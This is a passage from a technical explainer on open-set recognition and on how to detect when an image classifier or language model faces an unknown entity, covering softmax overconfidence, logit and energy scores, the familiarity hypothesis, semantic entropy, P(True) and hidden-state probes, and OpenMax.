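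$$z_k(\alpha)=s_k\,\alpha+a_k,$$

where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of all the others, and its probability approaches 100%. For example, with two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the gap is $0.2\alpha$. The leading class gets 55% at $\alpha=1$, 88% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=50$.

The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes throughout a region, which is very unlikely in a trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to make a network less overconfident, but the network still becomes overconfident farther from the training examples. However, Hein and colleagues also proved that a network whose logits shrink toward zero with distance from the training examples gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an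 input is far from those examples.

Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image cannot move outward forever, and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. To see how far is enough in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until networks trained on four datasets were 99.9% confident. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for handwritten digits to 28 for house numbers. The scaled images mostly had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers moved those values back into it, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

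Earlier evidence showed that a network can be highly confident about images that look like nothing at all. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeatedly made random changes to images and kept the changes that increased a network's confidence in some class. Within 50 rounds, they had images for all ten digits that people could not recognize as digits but a digit classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes was harder to fool with pixel noise, where its median confidence was 22%, but its median confidence on regular patterns was 88%.

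The patterns often contained some feature of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many patterns repeated the feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only features that distinguish one class from the others, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the region that real examples occupy. The part without real examples is the open space that Scheirer and colleagues had described for support vector machines. The fooling images came from a deliberate search, so they show that confidently labeled open space exists, but not how often an ordinary unknown object falls into it.

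### The largest probability as a score

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a simple detector that rejects an input if its largest softmax probability is below a threshold. This score, the *maximum softmax probability*, became the standard baseline for later methods. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%, but the score still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

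These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on how inputs rank by confidence. A confidence of 91% is far too high for noise, but it still helps distinguish noise from real digits if the network is usually more confident about the digits. Hein and colleagues trained a digit classifier that averaged 99% confidence on real digits.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same pattern in other data. A classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles was 72% confident on average about pictures of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, and the AUROC was 0.95. They also trained text classifiers on some topics and tested them on others. The AUROC was 0.95 with 40 known and 12 unknown Reuters news topics, but 0.75 with 15 known and 5 unknown topics from online discussion groups. The hardest case was a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text. Its confidence barely distinguished that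 text from blogs (AUROC 0.61), which are written in a fairly similar style.

A classifier can also have a high AUROC and still make many errors at the threshold a system would use. When Hein and colleagues showed house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles, its average confidence was 80%, compared with 95% on its own test images. The AUROC was 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the animals and vehicles also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

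Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, offer an explanation for why unknown classes get lower confidence at all. The usual training objective penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a good classifier learns to be less confident about inputs it is likely to get wrong. If images of unknown classes resemble these difficult inputs, they will get lower confidence too. Nothing guarantees that they do, and Boult et al. warned about this difference between uncertain and unknown inputs.

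### Better classifiers are usually better detectors

This explanation implies that improving a classifier on its known classes should also improve its rejection of unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues tested this on the standard benchmarks, using five different divisions of each dataset into known and unknown classes. Accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95 across datasets and three training methods.

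Some of this correlation could arise because certain datasets are easier in both respects. But it was almost as high, at 0.93, when the researchers varied only the training on TinyImageNet, the hardest benchmark. Longer training and more varied distortions of the training images raised accuracy from 64% to 83% and AUROC from 0.70 to 0.78. Two further refinements to the training then added less than two points of accuracy but raised AUROC to 0.83, so accuracy does not fully explain the improvement in AUROC.

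They then compared well-trained classifiers with the published baselines, which were networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. The table gives AUROC for the published baseline, a better-trained network scored the same way, and the better-trained network scored by its largest logit. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 take their unknown classes from a second dataset.

| Benchmark | Known / unknown classes | Published baseline | Better training, largest probability | Better training, largest logit |
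|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 / 4 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 / 4 | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals, vehicles) | 6 / 4 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 0.816 | 0.956 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 0.805 | 0.940 | 0.965 |
| TinyImageNet (varied objects) | 20 / 180 | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 |

Better training accounts for most of the gain, an average of 0.139, and changing the score adds 0.017. A leading specialized method, given the same improved training, was on average almost exactly as good as the largest logit. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better training rather than the specialized methods papers proposed.

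Vaze and colleagues found that the correlation was at least 0.99 within one family of networks, both for unknown classes similar to the known ones and for those unlike them. It was weaker across networks of very different designs, all trained on the same 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. There it was 0.88 for similar classes and 0.63 for unlike ones. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.99 for classifiers that learn to recognize actions in videos from a few examples.

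A classifier that often misclassifies examples of its known classes is also poor at detecting unknown ones. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) trained networks to identify types of epileptic seizure from brain recordings. The networks were right 55% to 74% of the time, and the largest probability they assigned to any type separated known from unknown types with an AUROC of only 0.55.

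Accuracy on known classes is a useful guide to how well a classifier detects unknown ones, but one can improve while the other gets worse. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained a classifier of bird species while penalizing features that species share within larger groups, such as families. Up to a point, a stronger penalty improved the rejection of unknown species while accuracy on known species fell.

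### Why the largest logit often works better

The *maximum logit score* skips softmax and uses the largest logit. In the example with cats, dogs and frogs, the first photograph scores 5 and the second scores 1, so this method keeps the difference that softmax removes.

Softmax also compresses differences among confident predictions. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both give probabilities that round to 100%, but the largest logit is twice as high in the second case. This matters because of how training affects the hidden state $z$ from which the network computes its logits. Ignoring constants, the logit of class $k$ is

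$$w_k\cdot z=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the list of weights for the class and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. When the network classifies an image correctly, making $z$ longer raises the right logit and reduces the training error. When the network is unsure, a long $z$ risks a large error, so training favors a shorter one. Vaze and colleagues observed that hidden states started at similar lengths for known and unknown classes, but grew much longer for known classes as training went on. The largest logit reflects this length, while softmax hides much of it.

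*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compared the largest logit with the largest probability on five tests. The largest logit had the higher AUROC on all five, by 0.005 to 0.033. It also did better on one benchmark in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026), scoring 0.966 against 0.937 for the largest probability. OpenMax, which also uses distances from the training data, scored 0.945.

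Some researchers prefer the energy score, which combines all the logits as $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. It is about 5.02 for one photograph and 1.02 for the other, so it also preserves the overall level of the logits. In the seizure study, it raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. *Open Horizons* (2025) found it the most consistent of several scores across three networks, although its AUROC was only 0.65 on the weakest network.

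### Detecting what is missing

The length of the hidden state shows that networks respond less strongly to unknown classes, but not what they fail to respond to. Dietterich and Guyer propose in their *familiarity hypothesis* that these scores work mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, not that something new is present.

Each number in the last hidden state indicates how strongly the network has detected some learned feature, and a logit is a weighted sum of these numbers. As a simplified example, suppose the "dog" logit adds 2 for fur, 2 for a snout and 1 for four legs. A dog scores 5 and a cactus scores 0, so a threshold of 3.5 rejects the cactus. The cactus's spines don't affect its score, because the network never learned a feature for spines. A fox has fur, a snout and four legs, so it also scores 5 and the system accepts it as a dog. A dog whose snout is hidden behind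 a fence scores 3, so the system rejects it.

Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features, those with values above a chosen threshold, in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With a threshold of 1, images of known classes had about 10 active features on average, compared with about 6 for images of the four unknown classes. Images of known classes had more active features at every threshold except the very lowest.

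The missing features could still describe the background. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of objects, including birds, boats and dogs, and treated seven other kinds as unknown. They then blurred only the object in each photograph of a known class. A feature that weakens after blurring must respond at least partly to the object. Some features instead grow stronger when the object is blurred.

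Sorting the features this way let the researchers trace why an unknown object gets a low score. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and favor the class contributed 6.2 less to the logit than in a typical image of a known class. Features that respond to the object's absence and count against the class lowered the logit by another 1.1, and all other object-related features together changed it by less than 0.2. Across all 857 photographs of unknown objects, almost all the variation in the score came from the first group. In the highest-scoring photographs, these features were even more active than in a typical image of a known class.

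The largest logit is also less useful for detecting unknown objects when the known ones are hard to see. It separated clear photographs of known objects from clear photographs of unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.67, but when the known objects were blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.54, almost to chance. Familiar features can be missing because an object is new or because it is obscured, and a score based on their absence does not distinguish the two cases.

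Another prediction was that training on more classes would help, because the network would learn more specific features. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Adding 80 other classes to the ten known ones in training raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes.

The evidence supports the hypothesis, but the detailed analysis covers only one fairly weak detector, and blurring leaves an object's outline visible, so features that respond only to the outline aren't counted. The hidden state may also contain evidence of novelty that the logits ignore. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in the final layer suppress features that are useless for telling known classes apart but helpful for recognizing unknown ones. Their method combines the features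 from before and after this weighting, and it outperformed earlier methods on several types of network. If they are right, a score based only on familiarity discards information the network has.

If the hypothesis is right, a new object made of familiar parts should be difficult to reject. The fooling images are an extreme case, since stitching alone was enough for "baseball". An unknown object is also difficult to reject when a known object is in the same photograph, because the known object activates its usual features and the score stays high. Someone can also add familiar features on purpose. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) reduced AUROC from 0.83 to 0.01 by making small changes to images of unknown classes.

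Invented names pose the same difficulty. A score that adds up familiar parts would give "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" a high score, and only a feature that responds to the whole name could show that the festival is unknown. This would fit HalluLens's finding that models accept recombined species names more often than brainstormed company names. But Dietterich and Guyer studied only images, so this is still a prediction for language models.

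### Similar classes are the hardest to reject

The fox in the simplified example is hard to reject because it shares so many features with dogs. To measure the effect of similarity, Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 unknown classes far from the known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories and 1,000 close to them. AUROC for the largest logit was 0.79 on the distant classes and 0.73 on the close ones. In a separate test, they increased the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, and AUROC fell by only about 0.006. The openness formulas of Scheirer and Geng are based on the number of classes and leave out similarity, which had a much larger effect in these tests.

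Lang and colleagues studied similarity in more detail with photographs of plants and animals. They trained one classifier on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then grouped the unknown species by the lowest level of biological classification they shared with a known species. For unknown species in the same genus as a known one, the largest logit had an AUROC of only 0.68 for birds and 0.75 for insects. Performance generally improved for more distantly related species. The researchers call the problem the "familiarity trap", because a network confidently mistakes the new species for its known relative.

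Plants and fungi were an exception. They were harder to reject than animals that are neither birds nor insects, even though they are the group least closely related to the training species. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appeared in the background of the training photographs, so the network had learned their features. The scores therefore depend on which features the network has learned, and biological relatedness is only a rough guide to that.

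Similarity between known and unknown classes also affects whether the largest logit is worth using. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) compared scores on divisions of ImageNet that varied in this similarity. They set thresholds that accepted 10% of unknown images, then measured the share of known images that were both accepted and labeled correctly.

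| Unknown classes | Score | AUROC | Known images accepted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different (dogs known; vehicles, devices and food unknown) | Largest probability | 0.88 | 55% |
| | Largest logit | 0.97 | 66% |
| Similar (known and unknown from the same broad groups) | Largest probability | 0.80 | 54% |
| | Largest logit | 0.84 | 52% |

When the unknown classes were very different from the known ones, the largest logit was clearly better than the largest probability. When they were similar, the logit had the higher AUROC but was slightly worse at this threshold. It was better at stricter thresholds. No probability threshold could limit acceptance of unknown images to 1%, because too many of them had probabilities of effectively 100%. A logit threshold could, but the system then accepted and correctly labeled only 21% of known images. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that none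 of the methods they tested offers a reasonable improvement over the largest probability when known and unknown classes are similar.

Unknown entities often resemble known ones. Wilson Brown has an ordinary name and, according to the question, an ordinary profession, so he is similar to the many athletes a language model knows about. In the bird study, he would be more like a new species in a familiar genus than like a plant.

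## What a language model's outputs reveal about an unfamiliar name

A language model gives every token a probability, much as an image classifier does for every class. The simplest test for an unknown entity is therefore whether the model's answer has a low probability, though a true answer can also have a low probability and a fabricated one a high probability. Two other tests of the model's outputs are to compare several answers to the same question and to ask the model whether it knows.

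### What a token's probability measures

A next-token probability measures how likely the text is to continue in a particular way. Suppose a user asks where the composer Frédéric Chopin was born, and a model that knows the answer begins its reply with "Żelazowa Wola" 35% of the time, "the village of Żelazowa Wola" 30%, "Poland" 20% and "a village near Warsaw" 15%. All four replies are true, but the most likely one has a probability of only 35% because the model can vary the wording and the amount of detail.

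Now suppose the user asks where the footballer Roman Lewandowicz was born. The name is an example of the kind of invented Polish name used in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* The model has no facts about him, but it can guess from the name that he is Polish, and from his nationality that he was born in Warsaw. Summed over possible nationalities $n$, the probability of that answer is

$$P(\text{Warsaw}\mid\text{name})=\sum_n P(n\mid\text{name})\,P(\text{Warsaw}\mid n).$$

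If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Polish" and, given a Polish footballer, 0.5 to "Warsaw", then the answer "Warsaw" has a probability of at least 0.45. A threshold of 0.4 would accept this fabrication and reject all four true replies about Chopin.

The figure of 0.45 could be a good estimate for a real footballer with that name, but it is a poor measure of whether the model knows him, because a sentence that begins "He was born in" already assumes that he exists. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can assign probability to a reply that rejects the question, such as "I don't know this player", but only if its training made such replies likely.

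To score a whole answer, the simplest method multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. This penalizes long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 30 tokens scores 0.04. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes this effect but can hide the one token that matters. In a ten-token sentence where nine tokens have a probability of 0.98 and an invented birth year has 0.1, the average corresponds to 0.78 per token.

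Claim-conditioned probability is a more elaborate score that takes into account whether the alternatives to each token would change the meaning. "Kraków" in place of "Warsaw" counts as uncertainty about the fact, but a different way of starting the sentence does not. This addresses the problem with Chopin, but not the one with Lewandowicz, where the model assigns a fairly high probability to a wrong answer.

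Scores based on token probabilities take little extra compute because the model already calculates the probabilities while writing the answer. However, the user needs access to those probabilities, which some companies do not provide. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of detection methods, these scores also tend to flag too many correct outputs, especially informative content such as named entities.

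### Why the probability of the name is a poor test

Another idea is to ignore the answer and check the probability the model assigns to the name itself. But common parts make a name likely whether or not anyone important has it. Suppose a model gives "Wilson" a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start of a name, and "Brown" 1 in 500 after "Wilson". The full name then has a probability of 1 in 5 million. For the actress Saoirse Ronan, the model might give "Saoirse" only 1 in 10 million, but "Ronan" 80% after it. Her full name then has a probability of 1 in 12.5 million, less than half that of the invented footballer's name.

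In this example, the probability of the surname given the first name would be a better clue. But later parts of a name can also be predictable because of spelling or grammar. *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition* (2021) measured how well GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicted names from a public database. In the name of the French village L'Hospitalet-près-l'Andorre, GPT-2 gave the letter "s" after "L'Hospitalet-prè" a probability of 0.993. It could predict this letter from the French word "près" ("near") without having learned anything about the village.

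A name's probability also depends on its length, because each additional token lowers it. In the Bielik study, token count alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.68 for two models and 0.61 for the other two. Probability could therefore distinguish the two groups better than chance without measuring familiarity.

Researchers had already found that image models can assign a higher probability to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. A generative image model learns how probable different images are, so rejecting low-probability images had seemed a natural way to screen out unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number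 of bits needed to encode each color value in an image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, while house numbers averaged 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits.

The whole distribution of house numbers was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few strange images did not cause this result. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. One of these, PixelCNN, predicts each part of an image from the parts before it, much as a language model predicts text. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles.

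For a simplified version of the model, the average and variance of the pixel values were enough to explain the difference, without reference to what the images show. A later paper, *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), describes the problem as particularly common when the new data are "simpler" than the training data. A name made of common parts is simple in a similar sense, although none of these studies tested the comparison with names.

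*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed getting around the problem by testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence contains around ten tails. Similarly, familiar images need not be the most likely ones. The test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but it is less promising for names. Famous names range from very common to very unusual, so an invented name can easily have a typical likelihood.

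### Semantic entropy: comparing several answers

If a model is guessing, it may give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed this idea into a score that ignores differences in wording. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
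2. Group answers that mean the same thing. A second language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all answers fall into one group and grows as they spread over more.

Suppose five answers about Lewandowicz are "Warsaw", "He was born in Warsaw", "His birthplace was Warsaw", "Kraków" and "Łódź". They form three groups, with shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The semantic entropy is

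$$-\left(0.6\ln 0.6+0.2\ln 0.2+0.2\ln 0.2\right)\approx 0.95.$$

Five true but differently worded answers about Chopin's birthplace would form one group and have an entropy of 0. Without the grouping, both sets would contain five different texts and have an entropy of $\ln 5\approx1.61$, so entropy would not distinguish them.

This version uses only the counts. The standard one weights each answer by its probability, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly, so the method also works with models that provide only text. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping.

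They also tested it on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but few other biographies online. This is closer to the problem of unfamiliar names, though the model may have learned about these people. Two biographies of the same person may differ only because one describes their family and the other their work, so the researchers split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The resulting score identified false claims better than asking the model directly whether they were true.

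The main drawback is having to generate extra text. Farquhar and colleagues generated ten answers per question, then used a model to compare their meanings. The comparison can also go wrong. When asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

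More importantly, the method cannot detect a guess the model makes every time. An answer with a probability of 0.45 would appear in all ten samples only about 0.03% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.95 would do so 60% of the time. The model's guesses about Lewandowicz's birthplace might vary between samples while its guess about his nationality, which the name suggests, stays the same. Questions about details that a name does not suggest, such as an exact birth date, should therefore reveal more. For the same reason, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* does not count a correct fact as evidence of recognition if anyone could guess it from the name or the context in the question.

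### Asking the model whether it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of having a model assess its own knowledge. In the first, *P(True)*, the model answers a question and is then asked whether its answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "True". In models with up to 52 billion parameters, this score distinguished right from wrong answers on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks, and larger models did better. Models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes self-assessment harder, but showing the model several of its other answers before it judged one improved the results.

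P(True) requires one short extra query, or several extra answers to show the model alternatives. It also evaluates a particular answer, so the model may assign a high probability to "Warsaw" being true for the same reason it generated that answer.

*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", predicts whether the model can answer a question before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output to the model and trained it on questions with known answers. The target was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct, so a question it got right four times out of ten had a target of 0.4. For a question about an unknown entity, the target would be close to 0, apart from lucky guesses.

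Training P(IK) takes many sampled answers and a way to grade them, but computing the score afterwards takes only one pass over the question. After training on trivia, the score partly predicted which arithmetic, code and story-completion questions the model would answer correctly, though its probabilities were often too high or too low. The score also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, even though the training questions came without documents.

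A model could give a high P(IK) because it has learned which questions are easy in general, without assessing its own knowledge. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the score reflected something specific to the model, but the effect was small. The distinction matters for unfamiliar names because a question about Wilson Brown's birthday looks as easy as one about a famous player's.

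Farquhar and colleagues tested a simpler version of P(IK), a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state. It averaged an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.79 for semantic entropy, and it did worse when the questions differed from those in training. P(True) had the benefit of up to 20 examples in its prompt, each marked as true or false.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were also poor at rejecting every listed answer, a weakness that resembles the problem of open-set recognition. The models gave accurate probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both the answers and the probabilities considerably worse.

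### Tests on names that do not exist

Most of these results come from questions about real things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) included the invented names from HalluLens in a comparison of 46 scores. The comparison used three older models, which accepted the invented names as real 96% (Llama 2 7B), 83% (Llama 2 13B) and 94% (Mistral 7B) of the time.

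The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models. For invented names, it measures whether a fabricated reply gets a higher uncertainty score than an abstention. For questions based on Wikipedia, it measures whether a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

| Score | Extra cost per answer | Invented names | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the reply | None | 0.70 | 0.61 |
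| Probability of the whole reply | None | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average probability per token | None | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Comparing alternative tokens | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | One more query | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Counting the tokens in a reply worked better on invented names than semantic entropy or P(True). The probability of the whole reply did almost as well as the token count, but its advantage disappeared after averaging per token, which suggests that it mostly reflected length. The per-token average had an AUROC of 0.43, which means that the models tended to assign slightly higher probability per token to fabrications than to abstentions.

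These figures do not measure how well the scores separate known from unknown entities, because both groups of replies in the first column concern invented names. A system can usually recognize an abstention from its text, without any score. A more useful test would compare fabrications about unknown entities with correct answers about known ones. P(True) may have done poorly partly because of the models' size, since Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models are better at assessing their own answers. It may also have suffered because this version did not show the model any alternative answers.

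Agnimo and colleagues found that the ranking of the scores changed much more between tasks than between models. A score that catches wrong answers about real entities may therefore do badly on invented ones.

### Fabrications with and without doubt

A model may invent an answer to one version of a question and admit that it does not know when the wording changes. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, released in October, used this to sort the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and settings for choosing tokens, and sorted the wrong answers into three types:

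- A *semantic illusion* is an error that the model corrects under at least one of these variations.
- *Expressed uncertainty* means that the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once.
- A *confabulation* is an error where the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, to mean wrong answers that vary at random. A model that gives Lewandowicz's birthplace as Warsaw, Kraków and Łódź in three separate answers, without expressing doubt, confabulates in both senses.

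Unknown entities should rarely produce semantic illusions, because rewording a question cannot help a model recall facts it never learned. The relevant distinction is therefore between confabulation and expressed uncertainty. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The model would therefore admit uncertainty in most of the cases where it had seemed free of doubt, if told to do so. These figures cover only questions that the model first got wrong, so they do not show how many correct answers it would lose by following the instruction.

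The confabulations that remained were harder to detect. Seven methods based on uncertainty missed 50% of them on average, compared with 36% of semantic illusions and 31% of expressed uncertainty. The results varied widely between methods. Those that used the model's stated confidence did best on expressed uncertainty and worst on confabulations, while those that used its internal states did best on confabulations. Each group had only a few methods, so this ranking is tentative.

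### When the model repeats the same fabrication

A language model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time, with no sign of doubt. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They then compared detection methods on these errors and on errors that varied. The table shows the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of trivia and science questions. The probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states.

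| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best method that needs no training when a model's errors varied, but it did about as well as chance or worse when the model repeated the same error. P(True) was the best of the three methods that use only the model's outputs, but it was also unreliable. Probes on hidden states worked better, and adding a second model improved them further. Larger models made fewer varied errors but about as many repeated ones, so semantic entropy's failure on repeated errors may matter more as models improve.

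The design of a test can also give probes a large advantage. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 for probes and at most 0.54 for methods that compare samples. But the benchmarks supplied the answers to be judged. The probes read those answers, while the other methods compared new answers that the model wrote without seeing the supplied ones. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the model's own answers.

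When a language model reasons before answering, the errors it still makes may be more likely to repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. On five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one mathematics set, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so they did not necessarily make more repeated errors overall.

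Reasoning could also change how token probability relates to correctness. In the smaller model, answers with higher probability were more likely to be correct when the model answered without reasoning, but more likely to be wrong when it used reasoning. A probability threshold chosen in one mode could therefore favor errors in the other. Nobody has yet repeated this experiment with invented names.

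In Tan and colleagues' method, a second model reads the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's hidden states contributes to the score. This helps because different models often make different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The method requires running another model and training two probes on graded answers. The second model may help less with names such as Roman Lewandowicz, which could lead both models to the same guess.

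## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Even when a language model repeats the same wrong guess with no sign of doubt in its outputs, its hidden states may differ from those it produces for familiar inputs. A *distance-based score* measures how far a new input's hidden state lies from those of the training data. In tests, such scores detect unfamiliar subjects and styles of text well. They are much worse at detecting small differences, and an unknown name in an ordinary question may make only a very small difference.

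### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, gave an image classifier an extra class called "unknown". Their method, OpenMax, uses the whole list of logits instead of only the largest. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. Each class therefore has a typical pattern of logits, and an unknown object may break the pattern even if it produces one high logit. The procedure has four steps:

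1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve turns any distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits and move part of each logit to "unknown". The part grows with the outlier probability.
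4. Apply softmax to the new logits. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

If $v_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $d_k$ the distance to its average and $F_k$ the fitted probability, step 3 computes

$$\hat v_k=v_k\bigl(1-r_kF_k(d_k)\bigr),\qquad \hat v_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_k v_k\,r_kF_k(d_k),$$

where $r_k$ falls from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth. (The paper's pseudocode prints $1-F_k$ in place of $F_k$, which would penalize images for being close to a class. Its text makes the intended direction clear.)

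Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 10 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "frog", so softmax gives "cat" 99.7%. If the photograph is so unlike the typical cat that OpenMax moves 70% of the "cat" logit to "unknown" and leaves the others unchanged, the logits become 3 for "cat", 4 for "dog", 1 for "frog" and 7 for "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" 93%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had made. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than the best threshold on softmax confidence, and 9,847 more than the network without any rejection. Many fooling images failed to fool OpenMax because the search that produced them had raised the logit for "baseball" without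 raising those of related classes.

An unfamiliar species of shark is harder to reject, because it produces nearly the same pattern as a known one. Bendale and Boult acknowledge this weakness. They prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only in the space of logits, where two very different objects can lie close together. In the benchmark mentioned earlier, OpenMax performed slightly worse than using the largest logit as the score.

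### The Mahalanobis score

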